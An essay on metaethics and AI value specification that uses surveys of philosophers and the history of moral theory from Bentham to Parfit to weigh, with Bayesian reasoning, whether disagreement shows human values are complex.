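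Some of the verdicts also depend on the order of the questions. Among respondents who would not push the man, 16.5 per cent also refused to throw the switch when they saw the switch case first, compared with 32.9 per cent when they saw the footbridge case first. Perhaps someone who has just declined to kill one person to save five feels some pressure to be consistent. Some of the measured disagreement about the switch therefore comes from the survey itself, since some of the same philosophers would have answered differently if the questions had come in a different order. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions and found that an order effect this strong was unusual.

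Specialists in normative ethics agree with one another only somewhat more than other philosophers do, which suggests that the disagreement about theory does not come mostly from people who have not studied ethics closely. Leaving out those who gave other answers, 48.7 per cent of specialists favour deontology, against 37.2 per cent of everyone else. Specialists are slightly less willing to push the man, and 87.8 per cent of them would throw the switch, compared with 82.1 per cent of non-specialists. They differ most from others on whether there are moral principles at all. Among specialists, 75.9 per cent are generalists, who think there are, against 58.6 per cent of others. That may only be because people who believe in moral principles are more likely to specialise in normative ethics.

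### Changes between 2009 and 2020

Bourget and Chalmers had run a smaller survey in 2009, but its published results may not be directly comparable with those from 2020. In 2009, 18 per cent of respondents favoured virtue ethics, compared with 37 per cent in 2020, which makes its support seem to have doubled.

Support for virtue ethics was 18.2 per cent in both 2009 and 2020 when Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments and counted answers in the same way. The headline figures are not directly comparable, because the 2009 survey covered 99 leading departments and the 2020 survey covered a much broader group. The 2020 survey also made it easier to endorse several answers, and its headline figures count someone who chose both virtue ethics and deontology under each. The 2009 percentages included people who skipped the question or did not know enough to answer it, which made every view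 look less popular.

They also compared the answers of people who took part both times:

| Answer, among the same people | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other answers on normative ethics | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Throw the switch | 74.8 | 67.4 |
| Don't throw the switch | 6.2 | 10.7 |

No theory was moving toward general acceptance. The most popular one in 2009 lost ground, the least popular gained some, and more people fell outside all three. Agreement about the switch also fell, and this was the largest shift among the same people on any question in both surveys, after adjusting for changes in how many gave other answers. The broad agreement on the switch is therefore not a sign that philosophers are converging on it.

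Most of the shifts were under two percentage points, but these are net figures, so they don't show how many philosophers changed their minds. If twenty people abandoned deontology and twenty others adopted it, the total would stay the same. Eleven years is also a short time in a debate that has lasted more than two thousand. The 2009 survey had no questions about the footbridge, the experience machine, abortion, capital punishment or eating animals, so comparing the surveys can't show whether philosophers are converging on those issues.

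### Whether philosophers fall into a few camps

Philosophers might disagree on a hundred questions because of one or two underlying differences in outlook. If so, knowing where someone stood on those would be enough to predict most of their other answers. Bourget and Chalmers looked for such differences using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of answers on which respondents differ most, then the combination that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

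The analysis covered 101 variables drawn from the whole survey. If the answers were unrelated, each component would account for about 1 per cent of the variation. The first accounted for 12.3 per cent and the second for 8.8 per cent. The first roughly separates philosophers who believe in objective facts, especially moral ones, and in knowledge through reason alone from those who do not. The second is harder to interpret, but may reflect how friendly philosophers are to science. The answers show some common patterns, but the two largest leave almost 79 per cent of the variation unexplained.

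The analysis covers questions about God, time and the meaning of proper names as well as ethics, so it doesn't by itself show that human values are complex. Bourget and Chalmers warn that the results depend heavily on which questions they asked. Careless or uncertain answers would also add variation that underlying outlooks couldn't explain.

The analysis measures how philosophers differ from each other, but people who share very complicated values need not differ at all. It does show that philosophers don't divide neatly into two or three schools whose members agree about everything.

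### The case that philosophers agree more than it seems

Some philosophers, notably Daniel Stoljar, think that surveys of current opinion understate philosophy's progress. According to Keren's *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, Stoljar argues that today's big questions are mostly different from those of the past, and that philosophers have largely converged on answers to the earlier ones. If he is right, a survey in any year will find a lot of disagreement however much progress the field is making.

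Chalmers accepts that this sometimes happens. Philosophers may have converged, for instance, on whether all people are equal. But he thinks it has happened to a smaller proportion of questions in philosophy than in the hard sciences. In moral theory, the survey's labels are also some evidence against Stoljar, because virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle, and deontologists and consequentialists still defend views recognizably descended from Kant's and Bentham's. Stoljar could reply that the current versions are new and that the old ones have few defenders left.

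That reply has some support. In an informal internet survey, Chalmers asked philosophers for arguments that nearly all of them think succeed. One suggestion was that simple versions of utilitarianism must be wrong because they would permit taking a person's organs by force to save others. Philosophers seem to agree more easily that a particular theory is false than on which theory is true. Such agreement rules out some theories, but not more sophisticated versions of utilitarianism.

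Keren argues that the main goal of philosophy is to understand its problems, so a lack of agreement is not a sign of failure. In the 2020 survey, 55.8 per cent of respondents said the most important aim of philosophy was understanding, and 42.2 per cent said it was truth or knowledge. If many philosophers are not trying to settle which theory is correct, their failure to do so is less surprising, whether human values are simple or complex.

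### Surveys of ethicists

The best evidence for widespread agreement in ethics comes from two newer surveys, whose results appear on a website called *ethics data*. The first analysed answers from 364 philosophers who volunteered after seeing it on philosophy blogs. About nine in ten specialized or had competence in some area of ethics. To reduce the risk of an unrepresentative sample, the second survey invited 136 ethicists from randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

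In both surveys, ethicists were closely divided over normative theory. They were also divided over what justifies punishment, whether zoos are acceptable, and whether employers and universities may give preference based on race or gender. But they split evenly on only a small minority of the roughly one hundred issues. In the first survey, 91 per cent of those with an opinion thought that abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester. This fell to 82.5 per cent for the second trimester and 51 per cent for the third. How far ethicists agree about abortion therefore depends on the trimester, and asking only about the first would miss most of the disagreement.

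Similar agreement may exist in more specialized fields. *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*, a survey of 824 bioethicists in the United States, found areas of consensus about how to conduct health research.

Ethicists may agree because they have similar politics. In the two surveys of ethicists, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one. On some issues politics made less difference than one might expect. In the first survey, for example, 47 per cent of the conservatives thought that capital punishment should be illegal. But only 10 per cent of them were pro-choice, compared with a large majority of all respondents. Ethicists would probably agree much less about abortion if more of them were conservative. Shared politics seems less likely to explain agreement on cases like the experience machine, which no political party has a position on.

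Even widespread agreement among philosophers might not mean that they have found the truth. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, examines this using Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 2 per cent if each has only a 40 per cent chance. Smith argues that we have no good reason to think philosophers are better than chance on many philosophical questions, because people tend to favour evidence that supports what they already believe, and intelligence does not protect them from this.

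How much this objection matters depends on what "human values" means. If it means people's present judgments, a specification has to capture widely shared verdicts whether or not they are correct. If it means what people would endorse after reflection, it matters a great deal whether the agreement comes from good reasoning or from a shared bias.

Respondents to these surveys agreed most about practices that people once defended. Everyone in the second survey thought it wrong to keep slaves, to imprison or kill people for their religious beliefs, or to make children do dangerous work. The survey had only 48 respondents, so a few per cent of the profession might still disagree. But Aristotle defended slavery, and hardly any moral philosopher would do so now, even though they haven't agreed on a theory of why it is wrong. Chalmers suggests that when philosophers converge on moral questions like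 equality, they may be following the rest of society.

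## The search for a single moral principle, from Bentham to Parfit

The surveys go back only to 2009, but the arguments behind them are much older. Since the late eighteenth century, philosophers have repeatedly proposed a short moral rule, and critics have answered with a case in which following the rule seems wrong. Philosophers then amend or abandon the rule. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who write about machine ethics, later took this record as evidence that human values are complex.

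We can view this history as a series of attempts to compress people's verdicts on cases. Suppose people have given yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 cases. Writing these out takes 1,000 bits. A 100-bit rule that gets 950 of them right leaves 50 exceptions, and identifying those takes about 282 more bits, because there are roughly 2^282 ways to choose 50 cases from 1,000. The total is about 382 bits. An amendment that adds 100 bits to the rule and leaves only ten exceptions reduces the total to about 278. If the same improvement adds 300 bits to the rule instead, the total is about 478, and it would be better to keep the old rule with its list of exceptions.

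Nobody can measure real moral theories this exactly, but we can ask whether each amendment made the theory longer, and whether it made the theory match enough additional verdicts to justify the length. The verdicts are people's present judgments, except where a philosopher argues that reflection would change them.

### Bentham and Mill on pleasure

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham judged every action by its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of those it affects. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, and he took the interest of a community to be the sum of its members' interests. This made moral theory much simpler, since one rule now covered both private conduct and acts of government.

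Bentham didn't think he could prove the principle of utility, because a chain of proofs has to start somewhere. But he challenged anyone who wanted to combine it with a second principle to say how far they would follow each, and why they would stop there. He knew that few people accepted the principle fully, and he thought the rest had either misunderstood how to apply it or had some prejudice they could not bear to give up.

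Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, presents an awkward case for Bentham. It compares an ordinary human life, full of achievement, understanding and close relationships, with the life of a primitive creature that feels only simple bodily pleasures but lives for a very long time. If the human enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, and the creature one unit a year for 100,000 years, the human's total is 80,000 and the creature's is 100,000. Bentham therefore has to say that the creature has the better life.

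Critics had long called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill, in *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, an extract from his *Utilitarianism* (1863), answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. The better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both would choose, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, no amount of the other makes up for its loss. Mill was sure that such people prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. He admitted that many people drift towards lower pleasures as they grow older, but believed they had first lost the capacity for higher ones, which comes close to disqualifying any judge who disagrees with him.

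Under Mill's amendment, the human has the better life. Sidgwick and Moore objected that the amendment abandons hedonism, because if the less pleasant of two experiences can be the better one, something other than pleasantness must make it better. Fletcher (2008) argues that Moore, at least, was unfair to Mill.

Whether or not Mill was consistent, his theory is longer than it looks. His test for comparing two pleasures, which is to ask people who have tried both, is short because those people supply the answers. A program applying the test would need their rankings or some way of working them out. Mill could fairly reply that Bentham needed judges too, since, as Mill pointed out, the only way to find out which of two pains is sharper is to ask people who have felt both.

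### Sidgwick and the egoist

Sidgwick went back to judging pleasures by quantity alone and made the theory more exact. According to Skelton, he replaced an action's tendency to promote happiness with the requirement to do whatever actually produces the most happiness. He also rejected Bentham's idea that a pleasure is worth more because it is nearer in time. Neither change made the theory noticeably longer.

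In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick also tried to show that the ordinary rules of morality follow from the utilitarian principle. Most people accept, for example, that we should tell the truth but may sometimes lie. The rule against lying doesn't specify when lying is acceptable, and it can conflict with other rules, such as the rule against harming people. Sidgwick argued that we need a further principle to settle these questions, and that concern for everyone's happiness supplies it. If he was right, a large part of common-sense morality, including its exceptions, can be compressed into one sentence.

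The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) reports a complaint by the philosopher Thomas Hurka that Sidgwick applied a double standard. According to Hurka, Sidgwick faulted theories with several duties because nobody can weigh the duties precisely, but did not fault hedonism, even though nobody can compare pleasures precisely either.

Sidgwick also had to add a rule for choosing between actions that produce equal total happiness. Suppose one action would give three people 6 units of happiness each, and another would give them 14, 2 and 2. Both totals are 18. Sidgwick preferred the equal distribution, though the principle of maximizing happiness doesn't favour either. Using equality as a tie-breaker complicates the theory only slightly, but someone who thinks equality matters in a tie may wonder why it stops mattering when the totals are 18 and 18.1. Moore later avoided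 the question by saying that in a tie either action is right.

Sidgwick could not reconcile impartial concern for everyone's good with self-interest. He found it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, but he also found it reasonable for a person to refuse to sacrifice their own happiness to anything else. An egoist can hold that their own happiness is the right aim for them without claiming that it is especially good from the universe's point of view. Sidgwick saw no way to prove such a person wrong, since the difference between one person and another is real.

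The two principles agree if doing one's duty is always in one's own interest in the end, as it might be if God rewards it. Sidgwick thought that without some such guarantee they must sometimes conflict. He ended the first edition by declaring the search for a perfect ideal of rational conduct "foredoomed to inevitable failure", in a passage that *Sidgwick's pessimism* (1992) reproduces. Later editions ended less bleakly, but Sidgwick had not solved the problem. He and his wife Eleanor spent years investigating the paranormal, partly in the hope of showing that people survive death, which they considered a vital support for morality.

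This failure is poor evidence that values are complex. Each principle fits in a sentence, and a rule that counted one's own happiness ten times as heavily as a stranger's would settle every conflict between them while adding only a few bits to their description. But neither principle gives any reason to choose ten rather than five, so people can disagree for a very long time about how to combine them even though both are simple.

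### Moore's goods

Moore, a former student of Sidgwick, agreed with him that we should produce as much good as possible but denied that pleasure is the only good. In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the most valuable things we know of.

He also held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore thought the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony has little or no value in someone who is not aware of any music. Hearing the notes without noticing how they relate to one another has little value either. Yet he thought the emotion and the awareness of the music together are very good, while the same emotion directed at something ugly can be bad. Moore also imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which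 exists. He judged this much worse than the same life with real objects, partly because the person's beliefs would be false. Seventy years later, Nozick expected readers to react similarly to his experience machine.

Moore could therefore accommodate verdicts that Bentham could not, but his theory took longer to state. If ten ingredients can each be present or absent, and their values simply add up, ten numbers are enough to determine the value of every combination. The number rises to 1,024 if every combination can have a value of its own. Moore did not say that the values of wholes are that irregular, but he gave no formula for them.

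Moore thought his answer to the question of which things are good in themselves was so obvious that it risked seeming a platitude, but his successors gave different answers. Ross, who admired Moore's theory, named virtue, knowledge and pleasure as the main goods, and added the distribution of happiness in proportion to virtue. Frankena later listed eighteen goods.

### Ross's duties

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) described earlier theories as a series of corrections. Egoists held that people should pursue their own pleasure. Utilitarians corrected them by pointing out that an equal pleasure matters as much when someone else enjoys it. Moore corrected the utilitarians by recognizing goods other than pleasure. But Ross thought Moore still treated other people only as possible beneficiaries, when we may also have made them a promise or owe them a debt.

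Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001. Moore has to say that you should break it. A utilitarian might reply that keeping promises also maintains trust. Keeping this one would then produce more than 1,000 units, because it strengthens trust, and breaking it would produce fewer than 1,001, because it weakens trust.

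Ross then raised the benefit of breaking it to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z can be as small as you like. After subtracting the damage to trust:

good from breaking the promise = 1,000 + x + z

good from keeping the promise = 1,000 + x

A utilitarian must break a promise if doing so would produce more good overall. Ross did not believe that people think about promises this way. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not weaken anyone else's trust, but he thought the promise would still bind.

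Ross concluded that several kinds of fact each give us a duty, other things being equal. He called these prima facie duties and offered a provisional list:

- Fidelity: keep promises, including the implied promise to tell the truth.
- Reparation: make up for wrongs you have done.
- Gratitude: return services that others have done you.
- Justice: see that people's happiness matches their merit.
- Beneficence: improve the condition of others.
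- Self-improvement: improve your own character and understanding.
- Non-maleficence: do not injure others.

Ross could shorten his list of basic duties a little, because justice, beneficence and self-improvement all come under a general duty to produce good. Other duties combine several basic ones. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes partly from gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly from an implied promise to obey, and partly from the good that the laws do.

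A list of seven duties is still short, but a program that contained only this list could not determine whether to break a promise in order to help the victims of an accident. Ross thought that we should break the promise if it was trivial enough, and that no general rules tell us how to weigh duties against each other. He held that keeping promises, repaying debts of gratitude and repairing wrongs usually count for a lot, and for the rest he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. A complete theory would also have to specify how to weigh the duties, and this would take up most of its length.

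Ross answered critics who called his reliance on judgment a defect by pointing out that Moore had to rely on it too, since Moore could not say how much knowledge is worth how much pleasure. Ross also saw no reason to expect all right acts to be right for the same reason. He thought a theory should fit the facts before it was simple, and he took the facts of ethics to be the convictions of thoughtful people.

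### Parfit's triple theory

Immanuel Kant, Bentham's contemporary, had proposed a different sort of single principle, roughly that you should act only on principles you could will everyone to follow. His applications of it were hard to accept. As Ross noted, Kant allowed no exceptions to duties such as telling the truth, even to relieve someone's distress. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon later proposed that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any principle that nobody could reasonably reject.

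Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) was the most ambitious recent attempt to bring these theories together. He thought that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists might be climbing the same mountain on different sides. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In a suitably revised Kantian theory, everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
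2. Everyone could rationally choose the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, and there are no others that everyone could rationally choose.
3. Since nobody could rationally choose any alternative for everyone, nobody could reasonably reject these principles either.

Parfit called the result the triple theory, in which the same principles pass the Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist tests. If the argument works, the three theories no longer disagree and can be stated together in one sentence.

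The second step requires that people could rationally choose the best principles even when those principles would leave them much worse off. Parfit believed that a person often has sufficient reason either to do what is best for everyone or to protect their own interests. An egoist will deny this, so the argument still faces Sidgwick's problem, because it depends on a premise that some people will not accept.

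Many consequentialists object instead that the triple theory judges acts by the best general rules, rather than directly by their results, as most consequentialists have done. The best general rules presumably forbid a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that would save five. But if nobody would ever find out and no further harm would follow, someone who judges acts directly by their results has to approve of the killing. Such a consequentialist may feel that Parfit has arrived at a different theory from the one they were working toward.

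Philosophers who agree on moral principles may still disagree about why they are right. One theory can often be rewritten in another's terms without changing what it requires anyone to do. A consequentialist may accept the triple theory's principles only because they make people better off, but a Kantian will think that is the wrong explanation. In a commentary that Parfit published with his own text, Susan Wolf doubted that a single principle was needed. She thought the different traditions may draw attention to different values, which sometimes conflict.

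The triple theory also leaves open what makes things go best. The complete theory may be quite short if the answer is pleasure, but if the answer is Frankena's list or Moore's wholes, the theory has to include all of that detail to define "best". Parfit could therefore have fully united the theories without making the description of human values any simpler.

### Pluralists and particularists

Pluralists accept that the search for one basic value has failed and conclude, against monists, that there are several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), pluralism is attractive because it matches the experience of making hard choices. People can regret what they gave up even when they are sure they chose correctly. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that this regret would make little sense if the better option simply contained more of the same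 value.

Monists reply that you can reasonably regret what a choice leaves out even if pleasure is all that matters. If you can give five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Bob, you choose Bob, but you can still be sorry that Ann got nothing. And if no number of doughnuts seems worth as much as a great friendship, that may be because people tire of doughnuts. Monists add that a single value explains why the things on a pluralist's list are good, which the list alone does not. Patricia Marino answers that if there are several values, an explanation that mentions only one is false, however tidy it is.

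It isn't always clear who counts as a monist. Someone who says that only well-being matters has named one value, but "well-being" may be a label for health, pleasure, achievement and other goods. As Ruth Chang points out, the simpler a monist makes the good, the harder it is to explain why choices seem so complicated. A monist who gives a more complex account of the good moves closer to pluralism.

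Particularists go further than Ross, who believed that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), denies that reasons are so constant. If you lend me a book, that is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but if I discover that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason at all to do so. A defender of principles can reply that the rule was badly worded and that the correct rule is to return things to their rightful owners. That correction is easy to make, but particularists expect the new rule to need correcting too.

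John McDowell, in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), argued that no set of rules could capture everything a virtuous person knows. However carefully the rules were written, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Many pluralists likewise rely on the practical wisdom of a good judge who sees what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can make moral judgment look like a kind of magical vision unless pluralists also explain how it works.

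Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described without moral words, the examples would not help anyone judge new cases, so anyone who has learned the word must have grasped some pattern. McDowell would answer that only people who share certain concerns can see the pattern, much as friends with the same sense of humour can agree about a new joke without having a formula for what is funny. But the friends are still responding to words and faces, so something about these must guide them.

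The argument from learning seems right that a pattern exists, but children's ability to learn it from a modest number of examples does not show that the whole pattern is short. A human brain is finite, so a program that reproduced one person's verdicts would be finite too, but it might be enormous. Children learn to recognize dogs from a limited number of examples, and nobody has a short rule for recognizing dogs. McDowell could be right that no one will ever write out the code, even though the pattern exists. Children also begin with human brains and emotions, which may supply much of the pattern before anyone teaches them the word.

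### Rejecting the verdicts

All these amendments assume that the troublesome verdicts were correct, but some monists would rather reject the verdicts. Ross held that the main moral convictions of ordinary people are knowledge from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend a utilitarianism close to Sidgwick's, object to this assumption because they doubt most of our moral intuitions.

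If the 50 verdicts that the 100-bit rule failed to match were all mistakes, the rule needs no exceptions. Similarly, people who fit a curve to measurements do not make it pass through every point, because some of the points are errors. But we could defend any rule this way, even "Always obey the oldest person in the room", by dismissing every verdict against it as a mistake.

So a monist needs some reason to distrust a verdict besides its conflict with the theory. There is some reason to distrust verdicts about the switch case, because philosophers' answers depended on the order in which they saw the questions. Such a reason is harder to find for promises. Ross tried seriously to give up his belief that promises bind apart from their results, and reported that he could not. He compared moral convictions to sense perceptions, which we reject as illusions when they conflict with more accurate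 ones. He thought we should reject a moral conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection.

Rejecting verdicts can help to simplify only the values people would endorse after reflection, not their present judgments.

### How long the search has lasted

Parfit had a more hopeful explanation of the failure to agree. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that religious belief had long prevented the free development of moral reasoning. Only a few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work, and many people began to study it systematically only around 1960. He thought it too early to tell whether ethics would reach agreement as mathematics has.

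If Parfit was right, the search has lasted closer to seventy years than 2,500, so a lack of agreement is less surprising even if the correct theory is short. But religious philosophers also contributed to the search. Kant, for example, believed in God but offered arguments that an atheist could accept. Bentham's principle needed no religious premise, and people have been testing it against cases for more than two centuries.

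Agreement about theories can also weaken. In 1930, Ross spent little time on egoism and hedonistic utilitarianism, partly because philosophers had largely agreed that neither was satisfactory. Egoism still has few defenders, but hedonistic utilitarianism again has some able defenders, including de Lazari-Radek and Singer.

Agreement about slavery has been much more stable. When Bentham published his principle, slavery was legal in the British colonies and much of the Americas. Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. But this agreement does little to help anyone choose between the theories. A utilitarian condemns slavery for the misery it causes, a Kantian because it treats people as mere tools, and a follower of Ross because it injures them and denies them what they deserve.

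## The argument from disagreement to complexity

Some writers on AI infer from this history that human values are complex. Their argument has four steps:

1. Capable people have searched for a short moral theory for a long time.
2. If human values had a short description, these people would probably have found it, and moral philosophers would have come to accept it.
3. Moral philosophers have not come to accept any short theory.
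4. So human values probably have no short description.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, and the main doubt about step 1 is how long the serious search has lasted. Most of the difficulty is in step 2, which combines the predictions that someone would have found the theory and that other philosophers would have recognized it as correct. Step 2 also assumes that people's values are similar, since people who each cared about a different simple thing might never agree.

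Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. If Ann is one of a million people who each buy one ticket in a fair lottery, she probably won't win. But if she does win, we shouldn't conclude that someone probably rigged the draw, because most people who rig a draw would not rig it for Ann. Similarly, the argument from disagreement also needs a premise about how likely philosophers would be to disagree if values were complex.

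### Two versions of the argument

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) takes its version of the argument from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but do not seem to have knowledge. A similar case is someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier. Other philosophers repaired the definition, critics found new counterexamples, and Brian Weatherson later called the process a merry-go-round.

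Muehlhauser and Helm also thought there was a "moral theory merry-go-round". Hedonistic utilitarianism seems to require plugging into the experience machine. A strict theory of duty might forbid you to stop and save a car crash victim if you have promised to meet someone for lunch. More sophisticated theories have their own counterexamples.

To show what is at stake, they imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent moral principles you give it, throughout the universe and forever. The genie follows its instructions to the letter and has enough power to do so in ways nobody expected. If you ask it to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If you ask it to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people's brains so that they only want to lie on the ground, because their desires would then never conflict.

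They called these cases intuition pumps, Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that draw out an intuition rather than prove a conclusion. They admitted they could not show that every existing theory would fail, and listed thirteen kinds they had no room to examine, including rule utilitarianism and Ross's duties. They concluded only from the merry-go-round itself that nobody has yet identified a moral theory that would produce a universe we want.

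Muehlhauser and Helm thought that cognitive science might offer stronger evidence. In one experiment they describe, men looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him why he had chosen it. Very few of the men noticed the switch. The rest gave reasons such as liking her smile, even when the woman they had chosen looked solemn. Other studies suggest that the brain has more than one system for valuing things. One repeats actions that brought rewards before, while another plans towards goals.

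The photograph experiment is better evidence that people's values are hard to specify than that they are complex. A man who can't explain why he prefers one face to another might still have a very simple preference. The experiment also weakens the argument from a failed search, because people who don't know what drives their judgments could easily miss a short rule behind them. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that the planning system may contain a consistent set of values that is hard to see in people's behaviour because other systems also affect what they do. They also allow that the values people would hold after reflection might be simpler than their present ones.

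A more informal version comes from an online discussion of whether simple moral theories are too simple. One participant argued that no really simple model is likely to describe values that formed over millions of years of accidents in a complicated environment. He thought this even less likely because many clever people had looked for simple answers and found none good enough. Here the failed search only supplements an argument from evolution. Another participant replied that people should still try simple answers first and accept complications only when they find a definite error. That advice is sensible, but it would be equally sensible if the right answer turned out to be complex.

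### Disagreement compared with poor fit

Philosophers disagree about moral theories, and no theory fits all the verdicts it has to explain. The imperfect fit bears more directly on complexity than the disagreement does, because description length depends on how well a short rule matches the verdicts.

Suppose every moral philosopher accepted classic utilitarianism tomorrow, but people still recoiled from pushing the man off the footbridge. A program that reproduced people's present judgments would have to be as long as before. Suppose instead that someone wrote a one-page program that matched people's verdicts in 990 out of 1,000 new cases, but half of moral philosophers rejected it because it gave the wrong reasons for those verdicts. People's present judgments would then be fairly simple, even if philosophers kept arguing.

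Disagreement is indirect evidence that human values are complex. If a short theory fitted people's moral verdicts very well, philosophers would probably notice, and many would accept it. Their disagreement suggests that no known short theory fits that well. But someone who has already checked the theories against the verdicts learns little more about complexity from hearing that philosophers disagree.

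It would be a mistake to count poor fit and the resulting disagreement as separate evidence. If poor fit is three times as probable when values are complex as when they are simple, observing it raises the probability of complexity from 50 to 75 per cent. Counting the disagreement as further evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 90 per cent without any new information.

A related complaint is that many theories are too incomplete to test. In the 2011 exchange about whether values would stay complex after reflection, one of Dai's critics pointed out that utilitarians had made little progress in sixty years towards a theory precise enough to program. They used their intuitions to decide, case by case, matters such as what counts as pleasure.

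Dai replied that, until recently, utilitarians had little reason to write such a theory and nobody had noticed some of the problems. New science might help with others, such as identifying pleasure in a brain. If he is right, people did much less searching in those sixty years than it seems. An unfinished theory might turn out to need a long description, but unlike a theory with a clear counterexample, it has not failed a test.

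### Putting numbers on the argument

Suppose someone starts out thinking that human values are equally likely to be complex or simple. If they are complex, let the probability of nonconvergence be 0.95, which leaves some room for philosophers to have agreed on a false theory. Let s be the probability of nonconvergence if values are simple. By Bayes' rule:

probability that values are complex = 0.95 / (0.95 + s)

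| Nonconvergence if values are simple (s) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that values are complex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |

If philosophers would probably have failed to agree on a simple theory anyway, so that s is 0.8, their disagreement is hardly evidence of complexity. If s is only 0.2, it is fairly good evidence. The 0.95 matters much less. Increasing it to 1 while keeping s at 0.8 raises the final probability only from 0.54 to 0.56.

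We can break s down into the two predictions in step 2. Let f be the probability that someone would have found a short theory if there were one, and a the probability that philosophers would then have accepted it. Leaving aside agreement on a false theory:

s = 1 − f × a

The argument is strong only if philosophers are good both at finding moral theories and at recognizing the right one. For s to be as low as 0.2, f × a must be 0.8, which requires f and a to be about 0.89 each if they are equal. If each is 0.7, s is 0.51 and the probability of complexity is about 0.65. If someone would certainly have found the theory, but philosophers had only a 30 per cent chance of accepting it, s is 0.7 and the probability of complexity is 0.58.

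The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone convinced by the evolutionary argument might already think it 90 per cent likely that people's present judgments are complex. The disagreement then raises this to 91 per cent if s is 0.8, or 98 per cent if s is 0.2. Someone who expects reflection to simplify values might think it 20 per cent likely that the values people would endorse after reflection are complex. The same evidence raises this to 23 per cent if s is 0.8, or 54 per cent if s is 0.2.

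### Other questions that divide philosophers

One way to estimate s is to look at philosophical questions where the complexity of human values is not an obvious cause of disagreement. If philosophers are just as divided on those, they might well have been divided about ethics even if values were simple. Bourget and Chalmers asked several such questions in the 2020 survey. The last two columns below are calculated as in the earlier survey table, and the figures for how often two respondents agree are approximate.

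| Question | Accept or lean towards (%) | Two respondents agree (%) | If evenly split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2, libertarianism 18.8, no free will 11.2 | 50 | 33 |
| Abstract objects | Nominalism 41.9, Platonism 38.4 | 50 | 50 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes 39.0, take one box 31.2 | 51 | 50 |

Compatibilists think people could have free will even if earlier events determined everything they did. Libertarians about free will think people have it but could not if their actions were determined in this way. Platonists believe that abstract objects such as numbers exist outside space and time, and nominalists deny this. Philosophers are divided almost evenly between platonism and nominalism, and also on Newcomb's problem, much as they are over moral theories.

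In Newcomb's problem, there are two boxes. One is open and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and a very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in it if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Suppose he is right 99 per cent of the time. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000. That seems a good reason to take one box. But the money is already there or it isn't, and whatever the closed box contains, you will have $1,000 more if you take both.

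In Newcomb's problem, each side can state its rule in a sentence. One-boxers choose the act that would be the best news about how much money they will get, and two-boxers choose the act that would cause them to get the most. The problem fits in a paragraph and is easy to understand, yet decision theorists have argued about it for more than half a century. So philosophers can remain divided for a long time even when all the leading answers are short.

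This problem isn't unusual. Chalmers points out that on 23 of the 30 questions in the 2009 survey, no view reached 60 per cent support. He also guesses that the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 may have grown by 10 to 20 per cent over the following two centuries. If philosophers settle only about one big question in ten over such a period, whatever its subject, s should be about 0.9. The probability of complexity would then rise only from 0.50 to 0.51.

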